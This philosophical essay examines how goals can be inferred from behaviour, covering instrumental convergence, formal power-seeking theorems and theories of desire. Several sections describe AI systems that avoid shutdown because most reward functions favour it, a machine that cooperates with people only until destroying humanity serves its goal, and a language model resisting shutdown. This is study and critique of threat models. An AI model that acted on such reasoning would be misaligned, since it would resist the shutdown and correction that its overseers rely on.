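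An experimenter can change the cheese to settle many questions about how finely to describe the mouse's goal. If the mouse ignores mozzarella, it did not want just any cheese. No series of tests will settle them all, and some, such as those about legal rights, probably have no answer, because a mouse has no attitude to such rights. The claim that the mouse wants cheese isn't wrong just because it leaves these details open.

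Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no single number measures how goal-directed a mouse is. The figure of 0.19 is its score for cheese, in that grid, compared with chance. But anyone who scores the same mouse in the same way will get 0.19, just as people who measure a train's speed relative to the ground will agree about it. Showing a stronger kind of subjectivity would require a case like Ella's, in which two observers apply the same standards to the same evidence and reach incompatible interpretations that work equally well. The cheese examples don't show this, since most of the interpretations in them differ only in how specific they are.

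An objective score would still not settle the dispute about inner causes. MacDermott and colleagues describe theirs as a measure of the evidence that behaviour provides, so two systems with the same policy in the same environment get the same score, whatever is going on inside them. Aunt Bertha and the machine would score the same over an hour of typed conversation.

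## Behaviour that almost every goal would produce

To score a mouse for goal-directedness, an observer has to start from a goal it might have, such as getting cheese. Some behaviour is predictable without such a guess. For example, people who are legally required to file a tax return will usually do so whatever they want from life, because failing to file can lead to trouble that gets in the way of almost everything else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) mentions tax returns as an example of a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with a wide range of final goals.

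Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that several things would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

The idea goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot, which would benefit from more computing power and from money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests a felt urge, whereas people file tax returns without feeling an urge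 to do so.

He combines this with a separate claim, the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be brilliant at all of these and want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

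If the orthogonality and convergence theses are both true, agents with very different goals can behave similarly. Neither thesis implies this alone, because the orthogonality thesis relates goals to intelligence, not to behaviour, and the convergence thesis doesn't imply that intelligent agents' final goals vary much. For example, a machine that wants to count sand and one that wants to calculate the digits of π might both begin by acquiring computers. Because these goals are clearly different, this is a stronger version of the many-goals claim than the one about shaped reward functions, which arguably describe a single goal in different numbers.

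The similarity has limits even if Bostrom is right. He holds that one can predict which instrumental goals such agents will pursue, but not their particular actions, because a very intelligent agent may find ways to achieve those goals that nobody else has thought of.

### What the farmer's work shows

A farmer ploughs, sows seed, pulls up weeds, sprays against pests and fences out animals. With each step, a neighbour can be more confident that the farmer wants crops, but none of this work shows whether the farmer means to eat them or sell them.

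Suppose the neighbour initially gives a probability of 0.3 to eating, 0.3 to selling and 0.4 to clearing the land for houses. After a month of sowing and weeding, houses are out of the question, and the other two stand at 0.5 each. The probability of selling has gone up, but only because the work shows that the farmer wants crops. Someone who already knew that would learn nothing more about selling from the weeding:

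P(sell | wants crops, weeds the field) = P(sell | wants crops).

In statistical terms, the instrumental goal, the wish for crops, "screens off" the final goal from the work. The final goal affects the work only through that wish, so the work is evidence about the final goal only through what it shows about the wish.

In practice the screening is seldom complete. A farmer wants particular crops, and the choice can reveal something about the farmer's goals. Forty acres of rhubarb, for example, are more than any family will eat, so the farmer probably didn't plant them just to feed a family. The choice reveals less when the crop is easy to exchange. With a good market nearby, the farmer might sell the rhubarb and buy potatoes to eat. Money is even easier to exchange, so the kind of money people hold usually reveals little about their plans. Foreign currency can be an exception, because a traveller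 who changes a few hundred pounds on arrival probably plans to buy small things locally.

The neighbour can also consider which aims growing crops would defeat. If a hated government is seizing every harvest in the district, a farmer whose main aim is to avoid feeding that government will leave the fields bare. Sowing is then evidence against that aim, although it is consistent with intending either to eat the crop or to sell it.

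Some of the farmer's preparations, such as building a loading bay beside the main road, may suit one purpose better than another. Once the harvest is in, the farmer has achieved the instrumental goal, and what they do with the crop depends directly on the final goal.

### Saving money and buying a motor

The woman who walks to the station puts a fifth of her salary into a savings account. Suppose a colleague thinks she must be saving for a boat, her children's education or early retirement. Later, she buys an outboard motor. The table shows how Bayes' rule would change the colleague's opinion, given some made-up but reasonable probabilities.

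| Final goal | Probability at first | Chance that she would save | Probability after she saves | Chance that she would buy the motor | Probability after she buys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boat | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Her children's education | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Early retirement | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

For the boat, the first step is 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.16 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.19. Saving hardly changes the probabilities, because she would probably save in all three cases. Buying the motor raises the probability of the boat from 0.19 to 0.84. Even someone saving for a boat probably wouldn't buy a motor yet, but she is 30 times as likely to buy one as someone saving for school fees.

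Watching someone save for another ten years wouldn't help much in working out what the money is for. A person who saved last year will probably save this year whatever their goal, so each further year adds less evidence than the one before.

Her saving is much better evidence about whether she has any plans for the money. Suppose the colleague had also considered that she might have no plans and spend whatever she has. If she had no plans, the chance of her saving so much would be only 0.05, so she is at least 16 times as likely to save this much if she has one of the three goals. The colleague can therefore conclude that she probably has some future use for money, but not which one.

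### One final state or three

These examples rely on common sense for the claim that most goals would lead a person to save. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a claim of this kind mathematically. A small example shows the main idea.

An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single final state, A. The right path leads to a hall, where the agent can choose among three final states, B, C and D. Once it enters a final state, it stays there forever. The agent wants the highest average reward over an unlimited time, so the rewards it receives at the fork or in the hall make no difference.

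Suppose an observer knows nothing about the agent's rewards and treats those of the four final states as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent goes left only if A has the highest, so it goes right with probability 3/4. If the hall led to 99 states, the probability would be 99/100.

Turner and colleagues proved a more general result, which does not require the rewards to be drawn independently. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The agent goes left in the 6 assignments that give A the highest reward, and right in the other 18. In the theorem, "most reward functions" means most of these assignments.

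For larger environments, the proof pairs reward functions instead of listing them. If an agent goes left because A is best, swapping the rewards of A and B makes B best, and the agent goes right. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so at most half favour left. The same argument works whenever one group of final states contains a copy of another group. If the larger group also has useful extra states, such as C and D here, then for some sets of rewards more than half of the reward functions favour the larger group.

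Turner and colleagues connect this with power, which they define as an agent's average ability to reach its goals from a given state:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\* is the value of the best policy starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

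Models of AI systems often represent being shut down as a single final state, like A. The theorem then implies that avoiding shutdown is best for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. If a ghost is to the left, going left leads only to "game over", while going right keeps thousands of other outcomes available. Staying alive is therefore best for most reward functions, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's score.

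### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to an agent that follows the best possible policy in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks aren't fully observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal. The version about final states also requires the agent to care about the long run. If it cared only about its next step, it would compare A with the hall itself and, with independent draws, would be equally likely to choose either.

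An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be best. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which going north leads to a place with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to a place with a power of 2/3, but north-east is best with probability 2/3. The northern place gives access to one more final state, and for an agent that doesn't want that state, going north is a detour. The paper uses this example to reject the idea that the best policies seek power simply by definition.

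A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption that agents are optimal. It covers any decision-maker that a change of settings can redirect from one kind of outcome to another. One example is a rule whose setting is a number from 1 to 6. The rule chooses A if the setting is 1 and B otherwise, so it chooses B for five of its six settings even though it doesn't plan or maximise anything. The paper contrasts this with a rule that chooses A whatever its setting. Counting settings can't predict what this second rule will do, just as counting goals can't predict the behaviour of an agent whose goals don't affect what it does.

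### Agents with random desires

Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become one, because trying would take most of their time and would probably fail. Gallow uses this example in *Instrumental Divergence* to separate the two parts of Bostrom's thesis. Something may be valuable to have without being worth pursuing, and predictions of behaviour depend on whether it is worth pursuing.

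Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asks what it would probably do. In a single decision between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one. The agent at the fork favoured the right only because it could choose again later. Suppose that going right instead led to B, C or D at random. Going right would then be worth the average of their three rewards. On Gallow's assumptions, including that each reward is spread symmetrically around the same mean, this average is as likely to be below A's reward as above it. The probability of going right therefore falls to 1/2, although there are still three states on the right.

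Gallow accepts that agents with random desires tend to favour acts that offer more choices later. In one example, a different prize is on offer each day, and the game ends when the agent takes one. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be the one the agent wants most, the agent will turn down the first with probability 4/5.

Gallow also finds that agents tend to keep their present desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. It may care about whether its desires change as well as about what it gets. Only one of the three possible outcomes involves new desires, and the agent will change its desires only if that outcome is the best. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3. This supports one item on Bostrom's list, although *A Timing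 Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

The rest of the list is less well supported. Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with playing, so an agent with random desires is more likely to risk its life than to take the safe option.

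The result depends on the safe option ending the game, which leaves the survivor with nothing more to choose. Outside such games, survival usually leaves an agent with more choices than death does, so a preference for more choices would usually favour staying alive. Gallow's example still shows that one cannot infer a tendency to stay alive from a tendency to prefer more choices without considering what decisions the agent will face. Gallow knows of no natural way to say which decisions are likely, and this seems to be a gap in arguments that rely only on random goals.

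An agent may also have no reason to acquire resources because doing so would interfere with what it wants. For example, if it wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, acquiring resources first would delay the milk. By contrast, Bostrom describes an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep acquiring resources to check the count again and again, as long as this didn't require giving up anything it cared about. Gallow argues that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources with few drawbacks means assuming something about its desires.

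### How to count outcomes

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a more basic objection to the theorem. Suppose the designers of an AI system replace its shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states in which it can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep. The system can move freely around Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there.

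In the fork, we could split A into ten states that differ only in how many sheep the agent has counted. There are then ten final states on the left and three on the right, so with independent draws the agent goes left with probability 10/13. This reverses the prediction, although nothing important about the situation has changed.

Most agents would surely value the ten states almost equally, as a defender of the theorem could point out. But then the states' rewards would no longer be independent, and not all rearrangements would be equally likely. To decide how many different outcomes there are, an observer needs some idea of which differences agents care about. This is fairly easy when the agents are people, but if the observer knows nothing about an agent, it isn't clear that 3/4 is a better answer than 10/13.

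Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. If A is worth 10 to an agent and the other states are worth less, it goes left, even though 18 of the 24 rearrangements would have sent it right. One reasonable reply is that the count is for observers who do not know the agent's values, but such an observer still needs a reason to treat all the rearrangements as equally likely. Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. It seems best to use the count only until the observer learns something about where the agent's goals came from.

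Most agents have more than one goal. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law. So even if almost every goal on its own favours having more of something, an agent with several goals may not pursue it by every available means.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the convergence thesis without counting states in this way. He compares the sets of probabilities that an agent could bring about from two positions. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. At present, the agent can pick any one and give it a probability of 0.5, with 0.25 for each of the others. With more money, it could raise the chosen outcome to 0.8 and leave 0.1 for each of the others. If *u*₁ is the utility of its favourite outcome and *u*₂ and *u*₃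 are the utilities of the others, the money is worth

0.3*u*₁ − 0.15*u*₂ − 0.15*u*₃ = 0.3 × (*u*₁ − the average of *u*₂ and *u*₃).

The money has positive value to any agent that prefers one of the three outcomes to another. Such an agent would choose the money, and would also give up something small or take a small risk to get it.

Tarsney acknowledges that real choices seldom fit this pattern, because gaining one possibility usually means losing another. The agent in a hurry could gain resources only by giving up its chance of delivering the milk on time. He also proves that no convergent goal of this kind can rank every pair of options. The idea is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a chance of nearly absolute power, since such power would put most outcomes within reach. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence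 arguments also need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One possible account is that an action promotes a goal by making success more likely, and Tarsney's example fits this account.

### "It wants this" and "most goals would lead here"

Suppose the woman's colleague knows only about her savings. The woman may want money for its own sake, as a miser does, or she may want it for some other goal, and most goals would have led her to save. Both explanations fit her savings equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what she will do next.

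| What happens next | If she wants money for its own sake | If she wants it for something else |
|---|---|---|
| Her savings reach the price of a boat | Goes on saving | Buys the boat, if that was the goal |
| An uncle gives her a boat | Goes on saving | Stops, if that was the goal |
| The bank says that nobody will ever be able to withdraw or transfer the money | Goes on paying in, to see the balance grow | Stops |

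The first two tests work only if the colleague has guessed her final goal. The third works whatever she is saving for, because it leaves the money in the account but makes it useless. If she stops saving, the colleague learns that the money was a means to something, but not what that something was.

Explaining a person's behaviour by one goal usually allows more detailed predictions about that person. If the colleague knows that she wants a boat, he can predict that she will buy an outboard motor. The explanation that most goals would lead people to save doesn't predict any particular purchase, but it also applies to people he has never met, so he can expect many of them to save. Learning that she is a miser would give him no reason to expect this.

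A goal can cause behaviour that other goals would also have produced. A woman who saves money because she wants a boat would also have saved if she had wanted to retire early instead. Because so many goals lead to saving, someone who had never heard of the boat could have predicted that she would save.

Treating an instrumental goal as a final one can be a serious mistake. Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that wants only to calculate digits of π and cooperates with people as long as this helps it calculate them. An observer who thought the machine valued cooperation would expect it to keep cooperating. Bostrom argues that its behaviour would change at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity.

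A convergent explanation doesn't mention a particular final goal, but it works only if the agent has one. Tarsney sets aside agents that value every outcome equally, because they have, in effect, no final goals. At the fork, such an agent has no reason to prefer going right.

Suppose an agent faces ten forks like the first, each with four new final states, and goes right every time. An indifferent agent that tossed a coin would do this with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. An agent with goals, whose rewards were fresh independent draws at each fork, would do it with probability (3/4)¹⁰, or about 0.056. The behaviour is therefore about 58 times more likely from the agent with goals, but it doesn't show what any of those goals are.

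An agent that cares where it ends up should go left at about a quarter of the forks that have one state on the left and three on the right, because the state on the left will be the one it likes best about a quarter of the time. It would therefore turn right at ten such forks in a row only about one time in 18. A machine that always turns right would do so every time, so a record of ten right turns favours the machine over the agent with goals by about 18 to 1. Researchers face a similar problem when a language model resists being shut down, since it might value staying on, need to stay on to finish a task, or be repeating a pattern from its training.

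## Goals that make no difference to behaviour

The woman saves because she wants a boat, even though other goals would have led her to save too. She may also want things that have no effect on what she does. Suppose that on a weekday morning she can set out for the station or stay at home, and that she does whichever serves her goals better overall. Her job and everything that depends on it favour setting out by 8 points. If she has one further goal, the total in favour of setting out is

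8 + (value of setting out for the further goal − value of staying at home for it),

and the further goal changes her choice only if it makes this total negative.

| Further goal | Points it adds for setting out | Total | What would make it show |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stay in bed until nine | −3 | 5 | A later train that still gets her to work on time |
| To see her friend in the ticket office | 2 | 10 | A week of working from home |
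| For Saturday to be either sunny or not sunny | 0 | 8 | Nothing |
| For Saturday to be sunny | 0 | 8 | A way of changing the weather |
| For pi to be a rational number | 0 | 8 | Nothing, except perhaps a very strange belief |

A commuter's job always outweighs her wish to stay in bed, and her wish to see her friend favours what she would do anyway. Neither goal affects her behaviour now, but a change in her options would make them do so. Even a goal that she would give up for anything else would affect her choice if nothing else were at stake. For example, if she slightly prefers red doors, she will choose the carriage with the red door when two carriages are otherwise the same.

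Every outcome satisfies the goal that Saturday be either sunny or not, so that goal never affects what an agent does, just as adding 5 to the reward for every outcome doesn't change which outcome is best. But it's doubtful whether wanting Saturday to be sunny or not is having a goal, because wanting something seems to involve caring which way things turn out. Other goals make no difference only because all the options available at the time happen to satisfy them. If a traveller wants to get to the coast and both trains at the platform go there, her goal doesn't affect which one she boards, but it would if one of them went inland.

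She may care a great deal about whether Saturday is sunny. Suppose sunshine is worth 20 points to her and has a probability of 0.6. She can then expect 12 points from the weather whether she sets out or stays at home, so the difference is 0 however much she cares. This goal would affect her choice if she could change the weather. Nobody could ever make pi a rational number (a ratio of two whole numbers), so if she can want that, that goal could never affect what she does, whatever her abilities.

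### Desire as a disposition to act

Whether she can want pi to be rational depends on what wanting is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory identifies desires with dispositions to act. In its simple form, an organism desires *p* if and only if it is disposed to act in ways that bring *p* about. This implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. The philosopher Michael Smith has defended a form that avoids this problem: an organism desires *p* if and only if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring *p* about. The woman stutters, but not because she believes that doing so will lead to stuttering, so this form doesn't imply that she wants to.

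Dennis Stampe found a case that the belief-relative form still gets wrong. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and this makes her so nervous that she serves that way. She is disposed to do what she believes will produce a double fault, but she doesn't want one. The example of the climber who lost his grip from nerves raises the same difficulty for theories of action. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid the difficulty by defining a desire as a state whose function is to produce certain actions, whether or not it succeeds. The tennis player's belief doesn't count as a desire to double-fault because producing double faults isn't its function.

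The examples of the stutterer and the tennis player suggest that a disposition to act is not enough for desire, and other examples suggest that desire doesn't require one.

### The Weather Watchers

The philosopher Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), imagined a race of intelligent beings rooted to the surface of their planet. They have thoughts and feelings and take a deep interest in the local weather. But they can't move, speak or do anything else that an observer could see, and they have no disposition to. His argument against the action-based theory has the following steps:

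1. There could be beings that have thoughts and feelings about the weather but no disposition to act.
2. Such beings could want the weather to turn out in a certain way.
3. If wanting something consisted in being disposed to act, nothing could want anything without such a disposition.
4. So wanting something does not consist in being disposed to act.

The first step requires that the Weather Watchers lack even a tendency to try to act, not just the ability to move. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, counts a paralysed person as still disposed to act, because she would try to, and part of what makes paralysis frustrating is that trying has no effect. Strawson's argument concerns only public behaviour, however, so the Weather Watchers may still do sums in their heads.

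Strawson finds such beings easy to conceive of because he thinks having experiences is what makes something a mental being. To show that behaviour is not what matters, he describes a machine with a round hole and a square hole that sorts circular shapes from square ones. People can sort shapes too, but few would say the machine has a mental ability. Strawson says he is describing an intuition here, not arguing for it. He says other theorists see minds as the complex end of a range of systems for controlling behaviour, which begins with creatures like sea slugs. They may doubt that a mind with no behaviour to control makes sense.

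Ordinary life supports the second step. Roughley points out in *Wanting and Affect* that people want many things they believe they can't influence, especially in sport and the weather. To want sunshine, the Weather Watchers have to care beforehand whether the sun will come out, and nothing in the story seems to prevent that. Enjoying sunshine when it comes isn't enough, since people enjoy the sight of a baby without wanting a baby, or even wanting to go on looking.

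Someone who accepts both steps can still reject the third by weakening the theory. Millikan and Papineau require only that a desire have the function of producing action, not that it dispose anyone to act. This weaker requirement helps with people whose injuries have removed their dispositions to act, whom Strawson also has in mind, because a damaged state may keep its function, as a blind eye does. It helps less with beings whose ancestors never acted either, because it's hard to see how their states could have acquired such a function.

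### Wishes and desires

The entry on desire gives the human examples of wanting never to have been born and wanting pi to be rational. Milligan adds wanting to know what it is like to be a bat, and wanting something to happen on a distant planet long after everyone on Earth has died.

One reply is that these are only wishes. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, report an example from Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who say that a person may wish that Mozart had lived longer but does not desire it. This sounds right for Mozart but is harder to accept in other cases. Suppose a father wants his daughter's plane to land safely at four o'clock, then notices that his watch is slow and it is already ten past. Nobody can now affect what he hopes for, because it is in the past, but he feels exactly as he did before. If only a wish can be about the past, his desire became a wish when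 he noticed the time. One can use the words that way, but then the action-based theory leaves out much of what people ordinarily call wanting.

Milligan accepts that some of the odder examples look like idle speculation. A desire is helpless if the agent can do nothing to bring about what she wants. A helpless desire is also whimsical if she sees no value in what she wants for its own sake and it has no place in her idea of what a good life requires. A widow's desire to have her husband back is helpless but not whimsical, and it may affect her behaviour in ways that don't help to bring him back, such as continuing to lay his place at the table. Whimsical desires are therefore better candidates for having no effect on behaviour, though it is easier to doubt that they are real desires.

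Milligan answers this doubt with the example of a man whose best friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man has no interest in the substance, but he badly wants his friend to be right. Once he has read and understood the paper, he also wants the substance to be water. Milligan says this desire has a "borrowed seriousness" that comes from the friendship. The man can do nothing to make the substance water, and he isn't frustrated by this, so he has no reason to pace about or gaze at the sky.

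The example makes it plausible that someone can seriously want a thing that would otherwise seem trivial to him, but it doesn't quite show that the desire has no effect on his behaviour. Roughley lists other typical effects of wanting something, such as trying to find out whether it is the case and talking about it. The man might look up the results of the next space probe and tell his friend that he hopes the theory is true. He would then be acting differently because he wants the substance to be water, even though he wouldn't be acting to make it water. Even somebody who says "I wish pi were rational" has done something because of that wish.

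### What can trigger a disposition

Another reply is that people with helpless desires do have dispositions to act, but nothing ever triggers them. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, defends the action-based theory against examples such as a mother who wants her child to pass an exam without help. If she were disposed to act to bring this about, it seems she would be disposed to spoil what she wants. Wall argues that such desires are not real counterexamples once one looks closely at what the person wants and when people ascribe the desire. It does seem that the mother could be disposed to act in some ways, such as turning down a neighbour's offer of a stolen exam paper.

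This is harder to apply to the past or to pi, because no action seems suitable. The belief-relative theory also needs careful wording here. A person who thinks that nothing can change the past is trivially disposed to do everything she believes would change it, because she believes nothing would. She would then count as wanting Mozart both to have lived longer and to have died sooner. To avoid this, the theory has to require that she would act if she came to believe that some action would work. The new belief would trigger her action, as a blow makes a fragile glass break.

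But if anything can be a trigger, everybody is disposed to do everything. Milligan would be disposed to create universes, because becoming a deity with powers directed at creating them would count as a trigger. So there must be limits on what can be a trigger, and Milligan defends two. The first, which comes from Strawson, is that turning something into an agent can't be a trigger. Otherwise a pile of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would applaud if someone organised it into an opera lover. This limit also rules out the reply that the Weather Watchers would act if they had limbs and the power to use them.

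A defender of the action-based theory can answer that the Weather Watchers are at least disposed to acquire dispositions to act. According to Milligan, Smith regards the difference between having a disposition and being disposed to acquire one as a quibble (*Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, 1998). Milligan thinks the difference matters to ethics, because a man who is disposed to commit murder is corrupt, while a man who could acquire that disposition is at worst morally weak.

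Smith's answer still has some force. Suppose one Weather Watcher loves sun and another loves rain, and both acquire limbs and a dial that controls the weather. They would presumably turn it in opposite directions, and something about them now would explain why. However, the obvious explanation is that one already wants sun and the other rain. If so, their desires explain their dispositions to act and can't consist in them.

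Milligan's other limit concerns beings that are already agents. An agent's disposition to perform a particular action can't be one that is triggered by a change in her beliefs about which outcomes are desirable, or about which acts would bring about a desired outcome. If changes in beliefs about desirability could be triggers, one could say that Gandhi was disposed to commit mass murder, since he would have tried to if he had come to think it desirable and believed he had the opportunity. Describing anyone's character by their dispositions would then be useless.

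The part about means seems too strict. If Janet craves a mango and learns that a shop round the corner sells them, she may well go there. On Milligan's view, she wasn't disposed to go to that shop until she learned about it. That may be true, but on the belief-relative theory she also has a more general disposition to do whatever she thinks will get her a mango. She had that disposition before she learned about the shop, which only gave her a way to act on it. Similarly, if the woman who hopes for a sunny Saturday discovered a machine that controlled the weather, she would presumably use it, and it is reasonable to say that she was always disposed to use such a thing.

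For wishes about the past or pi, the new belief would have to be much stranger than news about a shop. A person might come to believe that paying a wizard £5 would make pi rational, although it isn't clear what she would then be believing. Perhaps she would pay, but it would be odd if her present wish consisted in what she would do in that state of confusion. The entry on desire similarly says that the existence of such desires doesn't seem to depend on how people would act if they were so foolish.

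### Desire without action

Other theories allow desire without any disposition to act. On a pleasure-based theory, to desire that something be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true and displeasure when it seems false. The Weather Watchers can then want sunshine, and a person can want pi to be rational if she would be delighted to hear that it was. Strawson favours such a theory, partly because he thinks that only conscious beings can have states that are about something, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire.

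Roughley agrees that the Weather Watchers refute the action-based theory but thinks a similar story refutes Strawson's. He imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have also lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and note whether it has met them. For Roughley, this is the core of wanting, an attitude one could express as "Let it be the case that *p*". He grants that people might not call it wanting in the everyday sense.

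His more ordinary examples are stronger. A cleaner who knocks on an office door wants to empty the bin, but she needn't expect to enjoy emptying it or have suffered at the thought of it being full. A person may also be disposed to enjoy foods that she has never heard of and doesn't want. So a disposition to feel pleasure seems neither necessary nor sufficient for desire. But the cleaner acts on her desire, and the sports fan who can't affect the match at least has feelings about it. The Disaffected Weather Watchers neither act nor feel, and no familiar example of desire resembles theirs.

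The learning-based theory comes from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, who is also the entry's source for the example about pi. He holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious process by which rewards shape later behaviour and thought. Carolyn Morillo had earlier identified pleasure with the release of dopamine in the brain's reward system and argued that desires are episodes of pleasure. Schroeder agrees that the reward system is the common cause of the effects people associate with desire, but thinks pleasure is one of those effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence for his view, including rats that apparently still enjoyed tastes after losing their reward systems.

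On Schroeder's theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel might still have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way. That sounds outlandish by the everyday idea of desire, but Schroeder is trying to discover what underlies human desires, so everyday intuitions count for less against him. Even if the reward system underlies every human desire, though, it would not follow that the Weather Watchers need a reward system to have desires.

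None of these theories easily allows for a desire that has no effects at all. Lauria and Deonna describe Maria Alvarez's view that a desire, unlike fragility, must show itself. A glass can be fragile without ever showing it, but nobody would say that a man wants a holiday if he never thinks about holidays, looks forward to one or considers taking one. Alvarez allows a desire to show itself in thoughts and feelings as well as in actions. If she is right, a desire can make no difference to behaviour as long as it affects the person's thoughts or feelings.

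### A score of zero

A purely behavioural measure can't detect desires of this kind. MacDermott and colleagues compare how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour with how well chance does. They proved that a system always scores zero for a goal if its decisions influence nothing that the goal's utility function depends on.

If decisions don't affect utility, every policy has the same average utility. The measure uses the most random policy that achieves each possible level of utility. Here there is only one level, and the most random policy that achieves it chooses every option with equal probability. Predictions based on the goal are therefore the same as predictions based on chance, and the difference between them is zero.

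For example, suppose a mouse likes sunshine, which has a probability of 0.3 whether the mouse goes left or right. If sunshine has a utility of 1 and its absence 0, both directions have an average utility of 0.3. The predicted probability of going left is then

e^(0.3β) ÷ (e^(0.3β) + e^(0.3β)) = ½

whatever the value of β, which measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. The score is log ½ − log ½ = 0, even if the mouse always goes left.

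Any influence, however small, changes this. If going left raised the probability of sunshine to 0.301, the predicted probability of going left would be 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.001β)), which approaches 1 as β grows. A mouse that always went left would then get the maximum score of 0.69. The maximum score is therefore the same whether the mouse has a lot of influence over the goal or almost none.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* includes an example of a stone that craves cheese but can't move. A Weather Watcher would get the same score as the stone, because the highest possible score for an agent with only one option at each moment is log 1 = 0. The measure therefore can't distinguish a being that longs for sunshine from one that longs for nothing.

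A zero can also be misleading about an agent that is acting. Suppose a villager dances in every drought because he believes dancing brings rain. Dancing has no effect on the rain, so he scores zero for wanting it, even though he dances only because he wants rain. An observer could correct this by calculating average utility from what the villager believes about dancing. If he thinks it makes rain more likely and always chooses to dance, he scores the full 0.69 for each choice between dancing and staying at home. But the observer would need to know his beliefs, which his dancing alone doesn't reveal.

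### The mouse without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a similar problem with a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Since no route leads to cheese, every route is equally good, and they conclude that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. The mouse scores zero whatever it does, but they point out that zero is also the highest score available, so one could equally say that everything the mouse does is as directed at cheese as it can be.

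MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. Discussing a different example, Rajcic and Søgaard likewise say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent, though it may be a sign that the model is inadequate. A score of zero is evidence of absence only if the score could have been higher. If a maze contains cheese that the mouse can smell, and the mouse wanders at random through a hundred trials, a score of zero is good evidence that it doesn't want cheese. In the empty maze, the score is certain to be zero whether or not the mouse wants cheese, so it shouldn't change the observer's opinion.

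An experimenter can test whether a mouse in an empty maze wants cheese by putting some in. Even while the maze is empty and a search can't succeed, the mouse's behaviour may reveal its goal. A mouse that expects to find cheese will probably sniff at the corners and avoid searching the same one twice, while a mouse with no interest in food may wander or go to sleep.

No experimenter can make pi rational, so a score for the goal that pi be rational would be zero in every environment. Someone who thinks desires are dispositions to act may say there is no desire to detect. On the other theories, the person may have a real desire that no score based on influence can detect, and an observer has to rely on what she says or how she feels when she thinks about pi.

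### Wanting and pursuing

It seems, then, that a person can want what she can't affect. But pursuing a goal requires doing something for its sake, and she can't do that while she believes that nothing she does will make a difference. The woman who hopes for a sunny Saturday can look at the forecast, but she does that to find out about the weather, not to improve it.

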